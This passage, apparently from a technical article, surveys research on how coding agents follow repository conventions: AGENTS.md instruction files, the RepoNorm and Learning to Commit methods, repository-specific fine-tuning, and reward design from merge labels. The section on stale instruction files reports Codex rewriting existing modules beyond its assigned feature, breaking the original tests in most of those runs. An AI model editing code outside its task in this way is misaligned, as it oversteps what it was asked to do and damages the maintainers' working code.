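Conventions that a tool can't fully check, such as contribution duties and preferred internal functions, can go into an instruction file that the agent's software loads at the start of each session. Automatic loading matters because agents may not open the file on their own. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which agents without a reminder opened a project's policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

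Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether repository instruction files help agents complete tasks. They used 300 SWE-bench tasks from popular repositories without such files and 138 new tasks from 12 less-known Python repositories whose developers had committed one. Four agents attempted every task without a file and with one generated by a language model. The agents also attempted the new tasks with the developers' own files.

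Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. Generated files also increased costs by 20% to 23%. Gloaguen and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that the files generally reduced success, but in the current version they conclude only that the files don't generally improve it.

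The agents did follow the files. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the files mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when they didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the cost. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that an agent can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar result with newer models. Claude Code and Codex attempted up to 17 tasks from three Python repositories with no file, with the full file in the prompt, or with wiki pages they could consult. In that order, Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of runs, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. The study was small, and Khatri calculated that it would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. In the near misses, Khatri found that the agents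 had made implementation errors, such as wiring a check incorrectly, that no fact about the repository would have prevented.

Neither study gives a reason to leave conventions out of the file. Both scored patches with behavioural tests, which pass whether or not the agent adds a changelog entry. A file could therefore raise compliance with a project's conventions from 0% to 100% without changing the pass rate.

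The best evidence on compliance comes from real commits. Voria and colleagues ran their scripts on commits that agents had made while an instruction file was in force, and could check 2,053 instructions. The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but the median was 100%. For at least half of the instructions, agents complied in every commit the scripts checked, and for many of the others they never complied. Some scripts understate compliance because they are stricter than the instruction, while others overstate it by counting a commit as compliant by default when they find nothing relevant.

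A commit doesn't show whether an instruction such as "run the linter" was followed, so the study couldn't check it. That is another reason to have the software run the linter.

### RepoNorm: deriving conventions and looking for exceptions

Many conventions exist only in the code or are scattered across guides and settings. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoNorm, which collects a project's norms before the agent gets a task. Each norm consists of a rule, the files it covers, when it applies, and any exception.

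He and colleagues begin with two patches that passed every functional check. In Jinja, a text template library, Qwen 3.5 Flash added a case-sensitivity option to the `groupby` filter. The patch passed 171 checks and included tests and documentation, but it lacked the `CHANGES.rst` entry that Jinja's contribution guide requires. In Tiktoken, which splits text into tokens for language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to encode text in chunks. When text contains surrogates (halves of character pairs that the encoder rejects), Tiktoken's existing code repairs the text and tries again. The new code omitted this repair, yet the patch passed all 18 checks.

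The changelog requirement is specific to its project, so the trainer should supply it with the task. In the Tiktoken case, most projects would want a new code path to handle bad input as well as the old one does, so that rule belongs in the shared reward. But only Tiktoken's code shows which repair to use.

RepoNorm works in three stages:

1. Extraction: A program scans the project's documentation, settings and automated workflows, and a language model turns what it finds into candidate rules. The statement "For new tests, use pytest" becomes a rule for test files that applies when someone adds a test. A separate check compares each candidate with its source and would catch a version that also covered existing tests.
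2. Inference: A language model reads the code and proposes unwritten rules, and RepoNorm then searches for counterexamples. In Jinja, the filters `first` and `random` both return a special "undefined" value when their input is empty, which suggests that every filter reducing a sequence to one value does so. `last`, `min` and `max` agree, but `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string. RepoNorm therefore narrows the rule to filters that select one element from their input. It also treats `min` and `max` as one piece of evidence, because they share a helper function.
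3. Verification: RepoNorm gathers the evidence for and against each candidate and searches the Git history if a specific question remains. It then accepts the candidate, rejects it or sets it aside for review. Past commits alone can't settle the matter.

The agent receives the accepted norms as text pages, organised by the files they cover. Each norm is marked as required, recommended or merely observed in the code.

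He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six Python repositories. Three models attempted each task with no added guidance, with documentation generated by a tool called CodeWiki, and with RepoNorm's pages. The researchers measured compliance with 160 reference norms, compiled separately. In the table, contribution norms cover tests, documentation, changelogs, style and type annotations.

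| Model | Contribution norms followed, no guidance | Contribution norms followed, RepoNorm | Functional tests passed, no guidance | Functional tests passed, RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% | 49.2% | 59.5% | 68.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% | 33.3% | 30.6% | 36.4% |

Guidance raised compliance by 7.4% to 10.8% across all norms, 31.6% to 45.4% for contribution norms, and 11.3% to 17.7% for norms that the task description omitted. The models already followed 88% to 96% of the norms on behaviour without guidance, and these rates hardly changed. The gains on functional tests, 5.8 to 9.1 percentage points, were not statistically significant.

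Even with RepoNorm, DeepSeek passed the tests and followed every applicable norm in only 10 of the 121 tasks, Qwen in six and Gemini in two. Supplying the conventions helped, but reviewers would still have had something to correct in nearly every patch.

In a sample of 300 norms accepted by RepoNorm, GPT-6 Astra judged 86% to be correct in every detail. Two people rechecked 140 of the norms the model had judged. They agreed with each other on 126, and with the model on 114 of those. RepoNorm accepted about 142 norms for each repository version, so if the 86% figure holds, around 20 of them would contain an error. The accepted norms fully covered only 21.9% of the reference norms. When an automated reviewer accepted more candidates, full coverage rose to 52.5%, but precision fell to 75.2%.

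The stricter setting is probably the better default, because a missing rule leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, while the agent may well follow a wrong one.

The six repositories were small, and each model had one attempt per task and condition. The agents used 33.7% more tokens with RepoNorm than without guidance. He and colleagues also warn that RepoNorm's pages can go out of date as a repository changes.

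### Learning to Commit: practising on past changes

A repository's current code shows that `fetch_with_retry` exists, but it doesn't show which mistakes an agent tends to make there. Learning to Commit, the method by Li and colleagues, keeps a project's conventions out of the model's weights and has the agent discover its mistakes by practising on old commits. The task descriptions leave out how the developers implemented each change. The agent compares its patch with the real one on the files edited, the logic, the internal functions used and the style.

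The agent records the differences in a skill document, where it can add, revise or retire entries. The document covers naming and style, internal functions and how to use them, the boundaries between modules, and maintainers' preferences on matters such as error handling. Because the entries come from the agent's own mistakes, the document can include little about what the agent already does well.

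Li and colleagues use "organicity" to mean how closely a patch resembles work that grew out of the project. They measure it in two ways, without running tests. First, they compare the patch with the real commit by counting lines and edited files and by calculating file overlap, which is the number of files both changed divided by the number either changed. They also count the agent's tool calls. Second, two language models compare a patch written with the skill document to one written without it and judge which is better on location, logic, redundancy and style.

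The experiment used a company's internal repository of reinforcement learning code, with 24 commits for practice and seven later ones for testing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the patches. The agent practised on either all 24 commits or only those in the same category as the test task, and it worked on them either one after another or in parallel, giving four practice conditions.

The agent did best after practising on all 24 commits in sequence. File overlap was 80% with the skill document and 61% without it, and patches were on average 69% longer than the real ones with the document and 159% longer without it. The two judges preferred the patches written with the document in 55% and 58% of comparisons. After sequential practice on same-category commits, file overlap was 71% with or without the document, and the judges preferred the patches written with it in only 26% and 46% of comparisons.

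Li and colleagues break down the judges' preferences for one of the four settings. Judges preferred code written with the skill document to the baseline on logic (50% to 25% of comparisons) and on avoiding redundant code (54% to 41%), but they preferred the baseline on code style (38% to 27%). This suggests that the document is most useful for describing a project's internal functions and architecture, and that style is better left to a formatter and the neighbouring code.

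These results are all uncertain because there were only seven test tasks. The baseline agent had no skill document in any of the four settings, so its scores should have been the same in each. Its file overlap still ranged from 61% to 72%, so a difference of several points between the agents could easily be due to chance.

The judges compare patches with the real commit, so a sound alternative can lose for being different, as it can with rewards for similarity. One judge is the same model that wrote the patches, so it may miss the same project conventions when judging. In one setting, the judges' figures differed by 20 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that language models can be biased or inaccurate judges. A maintainer could do a blind review of the seven pairs of patches in an afternoon to check whether the judges' preferences match those of someone who decides what to merge.

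### Adapting a model to one repository

A trainer can also fine-tune a copy of the model on one repository's merge labels and use it only for that repository. This makes most sense for a company with one large, stable codebase whose internal functions and architectural rules would take up too many pages to include with every task.

Learning project-specific weights takes many labels. With 50 labelled pull requests, the formula for these weights gives a standard error of 0.33 on a single property of the code, and with 5,000 it gives about 0.03. Because a project's conventions change, the trainer also has to favour recent labels and retrain from time to time.

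The larger disadvantage of training is that a team can't read the conventions in a model's weights or delete a wrong one, as it could in a skill document. Li and colleagues compared their skill document only with an agent that had none, so their study doesn't show whether further training would do better. A small team should probably start with a skill document and turn to training only if reviewers keep making the same objections.

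### What to leave to the shared reward

The shared reward should keep correctness, the absence of needless code, and other qualities that pass the transfer test. When an objection combines general quality with a project convention, the reward should keep the general part, such as looking for existing code before writing more, matching the neighbouring code, and following the project's written rules.

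An agent can only be trained to follow written rules if the rules are in its input. If the scorer and the agent both see each project's contribution guide as it stood when the pull request opened, changelog entries raise the score in projects whose guide requires them and make little difference elsewhere, so the agent can learn to check the guide. Without the guide in the input, training on the same merge decisions rewards changelog entries in every project.

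### Stale files and conflicting precedents

Any convention supplied to an agent can be out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` for status messages while the code used a logging library. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project.

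The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also changed existing modules to agree with the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests no longer passed. Xu and Wu attribute the agents' preference for the file to how the software presents the two sources. The model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower.

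Files like these are probably common. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed after the first commit. Files that are edited can still keep outdated lines, as *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that one author accounts for 96% of an AGENTS.md file on average, so a file may stop improving when that person moves to other work.

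As a remedy, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instruction file saying that existing code takes precedence when it disagrees with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every run passed its tests.

But that sentence would do harm in a project that is deliberately changing its conventions. If a team is replacing `print` with a logging library, most of the code will still use `print`, and an agent that gives precedence to the code will add more `print` calls. Xu and Wu tested only files that were out of date, so their results don't cover this case. The team could write that new code must use the logging library and that the remaining `print` calls are old. Written priority rules of this kind overrode precedent in almost every trial of *Precedent or Intent?*.

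Conventions derived from a project's code can also be out of date. A tool that learns from the code will tend to report what most of it does, and most of the code can keep following an abandoned convention for years. Giving more weight to recent commits helps only if the project has started using the new convention.

Instructions can also contradict each other, which *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists as a common mistake. In the Rust project aghub, an instruction file told agents to put new code in a folder that had moved, while a second file already gave the new location. Conflicting examples in the code are harder to spot, because agents may copy whichever file most resembles the task. Counting examples shows which pattern is more common but not which one the maintainers want to keep, so someone on the project has to decide.

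An inferred rule that is too broad can break working code. If an agent applied the first version of RepoNorm's Jinja rule to `sum`, the total of an empty list would change from zero to an undefined value, and templates that rely on the zero could fail. Each inferred rule should therefore come with its scope and the exceptions found, as RepoNorm's do.

### A team with labels from 200 projects

Suppose a team has merge labels from 200 projects and wants an agent that works in all of them and in others it hasn't seen. The team sets aside 40 projects for testing. The other 160 supply 100,000 labels, with 5,000 from each of the ten largest and about 333 from each of the rest. By the earlier formula, the effective number of projects is about 38. Capping each project at 500 labels leaves 55,000 labels and raises the effective number to about 158.

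The team next runs each project's linter on the first version of every pull request, drops those that fail, whether or not they were merged, and converts the rest to one layout. When the agent works in a project, the agent's software runs that project's formatter, so the reward no longer has to cover formatting.

Suppose 70 of the 160 projects require a changelog entry, in a dozen different formats. The team gives both the scorer and the agent each project's contribution guide, as it stood on the day of the pull request, instead of training the formats into the agent. For projects without written rules, the team can generate a list with a tool like RepoNorm and ask a maintainer to check it.

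Docstrings are a harder case, because 100 of the projects want them, 60 prefer short functions without them, and few have documented their preference. The team gives the scorer the code around each change and compares merged and closed patches only within the same project. Some projects will still have too few labels to show what they prefer, and the scorer could default to the majority's preference for them.

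The team's own codebase is one of the ten large projects, and the agent will do much of its work there. The team builds a skill document from recent commits, keeps it in that repository, and postpones any further training on the project's labels until reviewers have used the document for a few months.

Before using the agent, the team runs the reversal test on the 40 held-out projects with both the original and the trained model. Suppose the switching rate for docstrings falls from 75 points to 55. That would mean training has made the agent less responsive to the surrounding code, probably because the 100 projects whose maintainers want docstrings outweighed the other 60. The team then draws equal numbers of labels from the two groups and trains again, so that the agent is no longer rewarded on average for writing docstrings everywhere and has to look at the code to choose correctly.
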